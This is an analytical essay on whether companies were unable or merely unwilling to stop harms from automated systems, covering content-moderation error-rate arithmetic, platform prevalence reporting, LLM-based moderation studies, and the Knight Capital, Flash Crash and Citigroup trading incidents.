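# Algorithmic harms that owners tried and failed to stop at scale

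## What it means for an owner to try and fail

Large companies let software decide which trades to place, which videos to recommend, which posts to remove, and which advertisements to accept. Sometimes the software causes harm, and the company tries and fails to stop it, or says it has tried. The best-known cases include the trading router of the American broker Knight Capital, copies of the Christchurch attack video, disturbing children's videos on YouTube, hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar, and scam advertisements on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Other cases involve faults that engineers could see but not locate, and programs that nobody could recall after release.

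Suppose that two online marketplaces each carry one counterfeit in every thousand listings, year after year, and both say they are doing all they can. Engineers at the first have built every known filter, but counterfeiters keep finding ways around them. The second has had a filter for two years that would catch half the fakes, but has never switched it on because it would also hold up honest sellers. Customers and journalists would find counterfeits at the same rate on both sites, so they couldn't tell from outside whether a company was unable to stop the harm or unwilling to.

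The owner of an automated system is the company or person that runs it and has the authority to change it or switch it off. A lever is any action the owner could take that would reduce the harm, such as adding a filter or more reviewers, checking identities, or shutting the system down. When an owner says "we tried", the dispute is mostly about which levers existed at the time and what the owner would have had to give up to use them.

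### Stopping every instance and lowering a rate

A platform that handles a billion posts a day has to control the rate of harmful posts. If one post in a thousand is harmful, the platform carries a million harmful posts a day, and an owner that halves the rate still lets through half a million. Each of those may do real damage to somebody, and any one of them can end up in a newspaper as proof that the owner failed. The owner did fail to stop that post, but it also prevented half a million others that day.

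"We cannot catch everything" and "we cannot do better than this" are different claims that are easy to confuse. At scale, the first is almost always true, but it settles very little. The second is the one worth disputing, and a single missed post is not evidence for or against it.

Judging a rate requires deciding what to count. Facebook (2019) argued for counting views over items, since content does harm when people see it, and one post may go viral while another goes unread for months. The harmful share of items or views is usually called prevalence. Companies have often preferred to publish a more flattering number, the proportion of removed content that their own systems found before any user complained. For hate speech on Facebook, that proportion rose from 23.6% to over 97%, yet Facebook (2021) conceded that the figure does not show what the company is missing. A company that removes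 100 posts, 97 of which its software found before any user complained, scores 97% even if another 10,000 harmful posts stay up.

The prevalence of harmful content can change because of an owner's efforts or because of outside events. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after the company used large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. If Meta's own measurements are accurate, some of the nudity on the site in late 2025 was avoidable with a tool that the company had working within half a year, though the rate never came near zero. Prevalence alone is a poor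 measure of effort, because it can rise even when the owner works as hard as before.

### Four answers

When a harm goes on despite what the owner calls its best efforts, there are four possible explanations.

Strict inability means that nothing the owner could have done at the time would have stopped the harm, no matter what it was willing to give up. A doctor in 1900 could not give a patient penicillin, because nobody had discovered it. Unpreparedness means that the owner could not stop the harm when it came, but could have if it had prepared earlier, like a cook with a burning pan and no fire blanket. Sometimes the owner can end the harm only with a blunt stop, which also ends much legitimate use, as when a landlord can stop one leak only by cutting off water to the whole building. An owner tolerates a harm when it knows of the harm and could reduce it in a known way, but leaves it in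 place because of what it would lose by acting, like a café owner who has watched customers trip on a loose step all year and will not close for a day to mend it.

For a harm at scale, "stopped" has to mean "brought below some stated rate", or every owner will count as strictly unable to stop it. Whether an owner counts as unable or unprepared can also change with time. While the pan burns, the cook is as helpless as the doctor, but the cook could have bought a fire blanket the week before. If the same kitchen catches fire again a year later and there is still no blanket, the cook's failure begins to look worse than unpreparedness.

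"Tolerate" is the right word for the café owner, even in the fairly strict sense philosophers give it. They usually write about religious and political difference, but the same conditions apply here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a person tolerates something only if she objects to it (otherwise she is indifferent, or approves), has reasons for putting up with it that outweigh the objection, and does so voluntarily. Someone who puts up with a thing because she is powerless against it merely endures it. On the same account, a minority with no power to suppress its opponents may still be tolerant if it would not use that power were it to gain it. Similarly, an owner may be unable to stop a harm and also be unwilling to stop it if it could. Proof that a company could not act in a given year therefore doesn't show that it wanted to.

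The line between a blunt stop and tolerance is harder to draw, because an owner that refuses to close a whole feature is leaving a harm in place to avoid a cost. In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) uses the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost to work out what it means for an action to be open to someone. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle is difficult, but not costly if one likes the friend. Kissing a frog is costly, because it is disgusting, but it isn't difficult. Stemplowska argues that feasibility depends on difficulty, not cost.

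Most blunt stops, such as switching off a feature, are technically easy, and an owner that says it "cannot" make one usually means that it will not accept the consequences. That may be a good decision, because much of the harm from a blunt stop falls on legitimate users, who lose a service they relied on. A café owner who refuses to close for a day, by contrast, is protecting his own takings. It makes sense to distinguish the two refusals, but both are choices, and the owner has to defend them as choices.

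### What "can" means

All four answers depend on what an owner could have done, and "could" is hard to define. The oldest serious attempt is the conditional analysis of ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) presents it as the view that a person has the ability to do a thing if and only if she would do it if she tried. David Hume held a version of it in the eighteenth century. In the early twentieth, G. E. Moore gave the example that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but certainly could not have run two miles in five. He had done neither, so the difference lies in what would have happened if he had chosen to.

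This account is appealing when applied to companies, and it correctly describes the two marketplaces at the start. The first tried to remove its fakes, but they stayed up. The second didn't try, though it would have removed half of its fakes if it had.

Trying and failing then counts as proof of inability, but it should not. In a footnote to *Ifs and Cans*, J. L. Austin (1956) describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he was able to hole it in the conditions exactly as they were, not that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, or if the conditions had been better. Austin anticipated the objection that something must have caused the miss and so made success impossible that time. He attributed this objection to a modern faith in explanation, and replied that we ordinarily think of an ability as "inherently liable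 not to produce success, on occasion".

Defenders of the conditional analysis can reply by separating general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court, without a racquet, still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the line with a racquet and ball. On this view, the golfer kept his general ability but lacked the specific one when he missed. Whether or not this distinction rescues the analysis, it implies that one failed attempt does not prove inability, which is the point that matters for companies. An owner that built a filter, saw it miss, and gave up has learned only about that filter. Stemplowska defines trying as a sustained attempt, so that a failure does not come from giving up too early.

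A single success also does not prove ability. Anthony Kenny's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but still lacks the ability to hit it. Similarly, one good month does not show that an owner could have kept a rate of harm down for years. Such cases have led some philosophers towards treating ability as a success rate. In a simplified form of Romy Jaster's version, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This is close to a literal description of harm at scale, since every item that goes through a filter is another attempt to stop the harm.

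Austin is entitled to kick himself over the missed putt because of his record on short putts. A beginner who missed the same one could not justifiably say that he could have holed it. The test that Austin quotes from his colleague P. H. Nowell-Smith is similar: the person has managed tasks of similar difficulty often enough to rule out a fluke, and nothing prevented him this time. A long run of honest failures, though not a single one, therefore counts towards inability.

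What someone "can" do also depends on what we hold fixed. Jane can ride a bicycle, given her legs and her training, but not given that somebody has stolen her bicycle. Both statements are true, and which is relevant depends on why someone is asking. Similarly, a company's claim that it cannot lower the rate of harm is often true only given its present staff, budget and product design. But the company chose those, so holding them fixed counts its own decisions among the obstacles. A claim of strict inability must hold fixed only what the owner could not have changed, chiefly the technology and knowledge of the time.

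Knowledge is on that list because an owner cannot use a fix that nobody has thought of. Stemplowska imagines a prisoner who does not know that pressing a certain stone would open a secret passage. Pressing the stone is easy, but escape is still not feasible for her. Stemplowska adds that what we know depends partly on what we want to know, and that a person who blocks her ears to avoid learning how to spell a word has not lost the ability to learn it. So an owner that chooses not to measure a harm cannot plead that it did not know how large the harm was.

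Some agents cannot bring themselves to try. Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. He passes the conditional test because he would take one if he chose to, but he cannot choose to. Stemplowska tentatively proposes distinguishing such a person from one who is merely unwilling by asking whether any conceivable incentive would get the person to act. She makes an exception for people who refuse because they think the act wrong. The same test can be applied to a company by asking whether the rate of harmful items would drop if each one cost the owner a ruinous fine. If it would, the owner had been unwilling rather than unable.

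A large enough fine would make a company shut down its whole service, so under the incentive test a shutdown is something the owner will not do, rather than something it cannot do. The test does not show whether refusing was reasonable. It is also a thought experiment that outsiders can rarely run. Visible effort does not settle the question either. Stemplowska points out that whatever sacrifices an agent has made, one can always ask whether she was really just unwilling: "If she really tried to be faithful, she would be". Money spent and reviewers hired are therefore evidence of trying but not proof, and law and regulation have had to find their own standards.

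### Trying and refraining at once

Unlike the golfer, a company does not have a single will. Gaba and Joseph (2023), in *Content and process*, review research going back to Richard Cyert and James March in the 1960s that treats the firm as a shifting coalition of groups with different goals. The groups compete for the same money and staff and never fully settle their conflicts. The firm keeps going by attending to its goals one after another and leaving many decisions to its separate parts. How hard it works at one goal can depend on how it is doing at another. One study in the review found that airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when profits were low, apparently because the two together threatened the airline's survival.

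In such a firm, "we tried everything" may be the honest report of a safety team whose request for engineers another department turned down. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, gives a similar example. Four furniture removers drop a piano in a stairwell and trap a child under it, and lifting it takes all four. If three of them walk away, the fourth cannot lift it, however hard he strains, but their company could have lifted it because each member was able to do his share. Likewise, a safety team can be unable to stop a harm that the firm as a whole could have stopped.

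A harm can also continue without anyone having decided that it should. Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, borrows a case from Philip Pettit in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the measure would work, and whether they could bear the loss. Each employee answers no to a different question, so each opposes the sacrifice. But two of the three answer yes to each question, so if the group votes question by question, it will accept a sacrifice that none of its members supports. The same mechanism can produce the opposite error. One employee's memo for or against an intervention is therefore weak evidence of what the company chose.

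A company might argue in its defence that it was unable to act because its parts could not agree, but this argument is weak if its departments disagreed about a budget. Lawford-Smith allows that groups can be unable to act in this way. The German army, for example, had the weapons, training and access to overthrow Hitler. But any soldier who began to recruit others would soon have confided in an informer and been killed, so in practice the soldiers could not do their parts and the army lacked the ability. A company's executives can move people and money by instruction, and nobody risks death by asking them to.

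## Why a small error rate leaves many harms

Even when a company's executives and safety team all want to remove a harm, they first have to find it among a far larger number of harmless items. Software does most of the searching, and it misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones.

### How a platform filters

Suppose someone uploads a video. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a class such as hate speech, gives the video a score. The platform flags anything that scores above the owner's threshold, and may remove it automatically or send it to a human reviewer. Everything else goes up and stays up unless a user reports it, in which case a person or another program checks it again.

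Large platforms start with checks that take little computing power. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The first stage writes a caption for every video and scores it against many policies, each with its own threshold. Videos that exceed any threshold go to a model that approves them or finds a violation, and a companion model compares them with about 100,000 past violations to catch what the first model missed. A separate component learns to recognise new dangerous trends, such as pouring hot water on people, from fewer than 50 examples. In a similar system described in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), the first stage screened out 97.5% of traffic before it reached the model that needs more computing power.

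Recall is the share of harmful items that a system catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Neither number means much alone, because an owner can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or very high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases. Precision also depends on prevalence, which here means the share of all items, not views, that are harmful. Prevalence depends mostly on what people post.

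### A worked example

On the platform described earlier, 0.1% of the one billion daily posts, or one million, are harmful. If its classifier catches 95% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones, it still misses 50,000 harmful posts a day. It also wrongly flags 999,000 of the 999 million harmless posts. The platform flags 1,949,000 posts in all, and only 950,000 of them, about 49%, are harmful.

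The general formula is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

With the numbers above, that is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.000999), or 0.49. Harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tiny share of them produces about as many flags as catching most of the harmful posts. If one post in ten were harmful, about 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. If one post in 10,000 were harmful, about 9% would be correct.

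The owner can move the threshold. How much that changes each kind of error depends on the classifier, but invented figures for three settings show the pattern:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 200,000 | 99,900 | 89% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 50,000 | 999,000 | 49% |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 9% |

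Going from the middle setting to the low one catches 40,000 more harmful posts a day but also flags almost nine million more harmless ones, about 225 for each additional harmful post caught. Going from the middle setting to the high one spares about 900,000 harmless posts a day but misses another 150,000 harmful ones, or six spared for each additional miss. Few people would delete six holiday photos to remove one rude joke, but deleting 225 might be justified if it stopped a credible death threat.

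An owner can ease the trade-off by paying people to check flagged posts before removing them. If each check takes a minute, the middle threshold requires about 4,060 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day, and the low one nearly 23,000. The owner pays more in wages, but reviewers keep most false alarms from leading to deleted posts. So an owner that says its filter cannot catch more without removing too much innocent material may be right about the filter but omit what it could do with more reviewers.

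### Whether moderation at scale is impossible

The best-known defence of platforms on this point is *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), in which Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, argued that content moderation at scale is impossible to do well. People whose posts are removed will usually think the decision was wrong. Many decisions also depend on judgement. When Masnick and his colleagues asked moderation specialists at a conference to rule on eight cases, the specialists did not agree unanimously on any of them. And at scale, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Facebook users were uploading 350 million photos a day, so a company that judged 99.9% of them correctly would still make 350,000 mistakes daily, and a journalist could easily find some.

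Masnick named his theorem after the economist Kenneth Arrow's result about voting systems. He didn't try to prove it formally, though the point about scale hardly needs a proof because it is arithmetic. The theorem also depends on what "well" means, which for Masnick is moderation that large parts of the public would accept as right. He says explicitly that companies can do better than they do, so an owner that cites him to show that it can't is claiming more than he did.

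His point about judgement also matters more for some harms than for others. If specialists disagree about whether a joke is hateful, no classifier can agree with all of them, and even its recall depends on whose labels one uses. They have much less room to disagree about whether a file is a copy of a particular video.

If a large system will always produce embarrassing errors, listing them is a poor way to judge it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that lawmakers should look beyond correcting individual errors to the decisions made before any particular case arises. A review of her work in the online journal Jotwell summarises this alternative as learning from administrative law instead of from the courts. In the worked example, those earlier decisions are where to set the threshold and how many reviewers to hire. An appeals process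 would restore some of the 999,000 wrongly flagged posts, but the platform would wrongly flag another 999,000 the next day.

In a 2022 post on his blog Pluralistic, Cory Doctorow contrasted Douek's paper with Masnick's slogan, because Douek thinks moderation at scale can improve. The two positions are compatible, because a company that cannot catch everything may still be able to do better.

Owners that appeal to the trade-off between errors are right that some harm must remain, but not necessarily as much as people observe. The owner may be using a worse classifier than it could get, or paying for too few reviewers. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, found that the filter caught only 22% of hateful messages. Language models prompted with Twitch's own guidelines caught more, so AutoMod was probably not as good as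 the technology allowed.

### A test on Twitter

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested the reply more directly. They took all 375 million public tweets from one 24-hour period in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed hands, and had native speakers label 540,000 of them. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, while hateful tweets were barely more likely to have disappeared than neutral ones.

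That gap could simply mean that hate is harder to detect. It was hard to detect in the study, where no threshold on any classifier gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, tested without examples, reached high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers often confused hate with ordinary swearing, or with tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

But the classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. On those averages, a reviewer who read only the top 3.2% would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in every 345 tweets chosen at random.

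Tonneau and colleagues then simulated reviewers working down such a list, ordered by predicted hatefulness and by the attention each tweet drew in its first ten minutes. With the number of moderators the company reported, the reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue for English, and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. The researchers attribute the persistence of hate to resource allocation rather than technical limits.

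The simulation uses a single day's traffic and depends on reviewers reaching tweets soon after they are posted. The spending also counts as feasible in the study partly because it is below the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, 10% of turnover, which is a generous standard because 7.9% of revenue is a lot of money for most companies. But these objections are mostly about the cost. If the estimate is even roughly right, Twitter could have greatly reduced the harm with the classifiers and labour available, so something other than strict inability must explain why it didn't.

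### What language models have changed

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Platforms have been replacing older classifiers with large language models, which can apply a written policy and consider more context.

In simulations on production-scale traffic at ByteDance, Yang and colleagues found that the new system cut missed violations, weighted by views, from 0.255% to 0.146%, and wrongful enforcement from 35.4% to 22.3%. The model cost about $180 per million videos, while general commercial models would have cost over $3,000. In the live trial in *Filter-And-Refine*, which covered 12 kinds of violation, the platform acted on 41% more items and precision improved by 19%.

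In the better system, deciding whether to use the model that consults past violations involves the same kind of trade-off as setting a threshold. When the ByteDance engineers added that model, the system caught 53.6% of previously missed violations, up from 51.1%, but its precision fell from 85.4% to 78.3%.

Comparisons across models are more mixed. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), human reviewers beat every model in every category on a combined measure of precision and recall, although Google's Gemini models matched or exceeded human recall in two categories. Those models are now old, but *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that a newer small model, gpt-5.4-mini, left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged, while the older Llama-3.1-8B tended to flag everything. Small models matter because an owner that wants to check every post needs a model that is cheap to run.

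Meta reported in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its new systems had caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The average gain is much smaller. By November, the systems were making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations, according to a company statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Both are improvements, but the systems still make 87 mistakes for every 100 that people make.

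In the same month, Meta employees complained that the systems handled nuance badly, particularly outside English, and that some teams had lost up to half their staff. The complaints and Meta's figures could both be accurate, because an average can improve while the results for one language get worse. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* as reporting that language models were already handling about half of Meta's review requests by June.

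Wallace also describes how Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action in October. Meta blamed its network security systems, so we can learn little from the episode about language models as reviewers. But it shows a weakness in counting errors, because the mistaken suspension of a protest movement on its busiest day counts the same as the mistaken deletion of a holiday photo.

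### What platforms publish

Until recently, platforms published much more about what they removed than about what they removed wrongly. Meta first gave worldwide figures for precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta says it estimates precision by having people relabel a sample of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). It reports that precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026, so roughly one enforcement action in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

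Meta also has a more reassuring figure. It reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in a quarter. Both figures can be true, because the first is a share of the items Meta acted on and the second is a share of everything posted. If users post 200 billion items, 0.1% is 200 million wrongful removals. Neither figure gives recall, and outsiders can't calculate it from removals and prevalence, because removals are counted in items and prevalence is counted in views of the harmful content left up.

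YouTube publishes a counterpart to prevalence called the Violative View Rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. Reviewers estimate it by checking a sample of views, and it excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. YouTube (2021) put the rate at 0.16–0.18%, down more than 70% since 2017, and credited its investment in people and machine learning. The 2017 rate could therefore be lowered over time, but the fall doesn't show how far YouTube could have lowered it in 2017 with the tools of that year.

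These rates can also change even when users' behaviour doesn't. YouTube's rate rose slightly after it tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, because more videos now broke them, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples.

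Labelling errors matter because harmful views are rare, as in the worked example. Pinterest has a language model label a sample of viewed content every day (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model catches 90% of violations but also labels 0.1% of harmless items as violations. The measured prevalence will then be about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. An owner that knows its labeller's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured prevalence, then dividing by the share of violations caught minus the false-alarm rate. Outsiders cannot check Pinterest's result, because the company keeps its absolute levels confidential for sensitive policies.

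Meta announced in March 2026 that it too was using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect the change. Those reports showed a fall in nudity on Facebook, which Meta credited to better enforcement by language models, but some of the fall may have come from the new way of measuring.

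## Trading faster than people can intervene: Knight Capital

The owner of a faulty automated trading system may have only minutes to stop it before the losses threaten the firm, whereas a platform has months or years to improve a poor filter. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault that its staff took 45 minutes to stop. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the American securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

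### How the fault arose

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, took in orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent them to exchanges. A single exchange may not have enough shares on offer to fill a large order, so SMARS treated the order as a "parent" and sent out smaller "child" orders until it was filled. The software has to keep count of the shares traded so that, if a customer wants 1,000, the router stops once the child orders have bought 1,000.

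SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally had a counter of this kind. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the code so that another application could use it, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything switched it on, though nothing did for seven years.

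In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A "yes" sent the order to the new code on servers that had it, but still sent the order to Power Peg on servers with the old code.

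Knight installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers a few at a time, starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required anyone to.

### Forty-five minutes

Knight had a warning before the market opened. SMARS handled some orders for early trading that morning, and from 8:01 an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails identifying SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If they had read and understood the first one, they would have had almost an hour and a half to find the faulty server.

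When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

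That is about 1,480 trades a second, or nearly 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It eventually lost $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted. In 37 of the stocks, Knight made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

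### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. Sudden faults often come from the latest change, so it was reasonable to try removing the code they had just installed. They uninstalled it from the seven servers where it was working. But those servers still had Power Peg on them, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so they began running Power Peg as the eighth server had been.

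The total harm from a runaway system is roughly:

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act)

With most software, the owner has time to find the cause of a fault before doing anything drastic, and may have months if the fault is a slow one in a ranking system. At $10 million a minute, a ten-minute investigation costs $100 million, and a wrong guess can speed up the losses as well as prolong them. The owner can avoid these losses by stopping the system first and diagnosing the fault afterwards.

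Disconnecting SMARS would also have stopped seven servers that were filling genuine orders, and the router normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed American shares. A broker that disconnected at every odd reading would probably lose customers. But an interrupted morning would probably have cost Knight far less than the roughly $10 million a minute it was losing. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, which left them to improvise during the crisis.

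They also had poor information. Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in the 33 Account, which held trades the system could not match to customers' orders. But the account also held positions from other sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones had come from. Knight's main monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and gave no automatic alerts. It also did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them.

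### The missing controls

The 33 Account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they built up evenly, an automatic limit of $2 million would have tripped in about a second, and even one of $100 million in under a minute.

Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A customer's order for 1,000 shares should not lead to trades in a million, and software can check this without any information about flags or old code. Most of Knight's controls applied to orders before they reached SMARS. The firm also capped how far an order's price could differ from the market price, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening.

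The SEC also found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have revealed the missed server. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders above preset capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year. All these requirements had taken effect by the end of November 2011, eight months before the accident.

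### Could Knight have stopped it?

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). An owner losing its own money this fast clearly wants to stop, and who bears the loss is a useful test of that in other cases too. The remaining question is whether Knight was strictly unable to stop the trading or was unprepared to do so.

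Knight's best defence is that regulators have the benefit of hindsight. After almost any accident, an investigator can find some simple step that would have prevented it. Before the accident, that step was one of thousands the firm might have taken, and nobody knew which would matter. Knight also settled, so it never contested the SEC's findings at a hearing.

This is a fair reply to the finding about the double-check, which would have caught only mistakes in installing code. It is much weaker against the capital limit and the comparison of orders, because those work whatever the cause. Knight also had the technology, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies whose losses passed a limit. Other groups had written procedures for installing code.

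Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to produce real price quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance reviews never covered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

This suggests that Knight was unprepared. By 9:31, its staff had no good way to find the fault quickly, but the firm could have built an automatic stop months earlier with methods it already used elsewhere. Knight does not appear to have tolerated the danger in SMARS, since nothing in the SEC's account suggests that anyone there knew about it and decided to accept it.

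### A five-second pause

Two years earlier, an exchange had stopped a faster collapse without knowing its cause. On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster as other people traded more.

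The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's number. At its average pace, the program could have filled those orders by itself in under half a minute.

At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had set the software to pause trading whenever a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through, and an auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to recover.

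CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. An exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one episode cannot show what would have happened without it. But the timing fits, and a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, though it warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a trade-press report.

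The recovery was also incomplete. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before, according to the industry association FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting of Joint Advisory Committee*. The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

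The program that had set off the fall kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The exchange had stopped the E-mini's fall just by giving other traders time to respond, without repairing or disconnecting the program.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth over $7,000, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority gives a minute-by-minute account.

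A data feed happened to be down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of the real one. The box that the trader checked therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale. At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed every warning the system let traders dismiss, then clicked "OK" on a final screen that showed the value of the remaining basket as about $196 billion.

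Citigroup had far more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of the basket, as these rounded figures show:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked before leaving the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

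The execution program was also spreading the sale over the whole day. By 9:10:30, when the trader cancelled the rest, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the program. An index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the start. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute, which was around a third of Knight's rate.

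The people whose job was to watch for such errors did not help stop this one. The team that normally monitored the firm's own trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. That team sent an e-mail about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the problem first, after seeing a strange figure for the desk's exposure at 9:07, and then needed several attempts to cancel. About a quarter of the selling period remained at that point.

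A warning that a trader can dismiss without reading it is not much better than Knight's 97 e-mails. The FCA concluded that an absolute limit on a basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and its London desk got one 11 days after the incident. Citigroup also cut its maximum order for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

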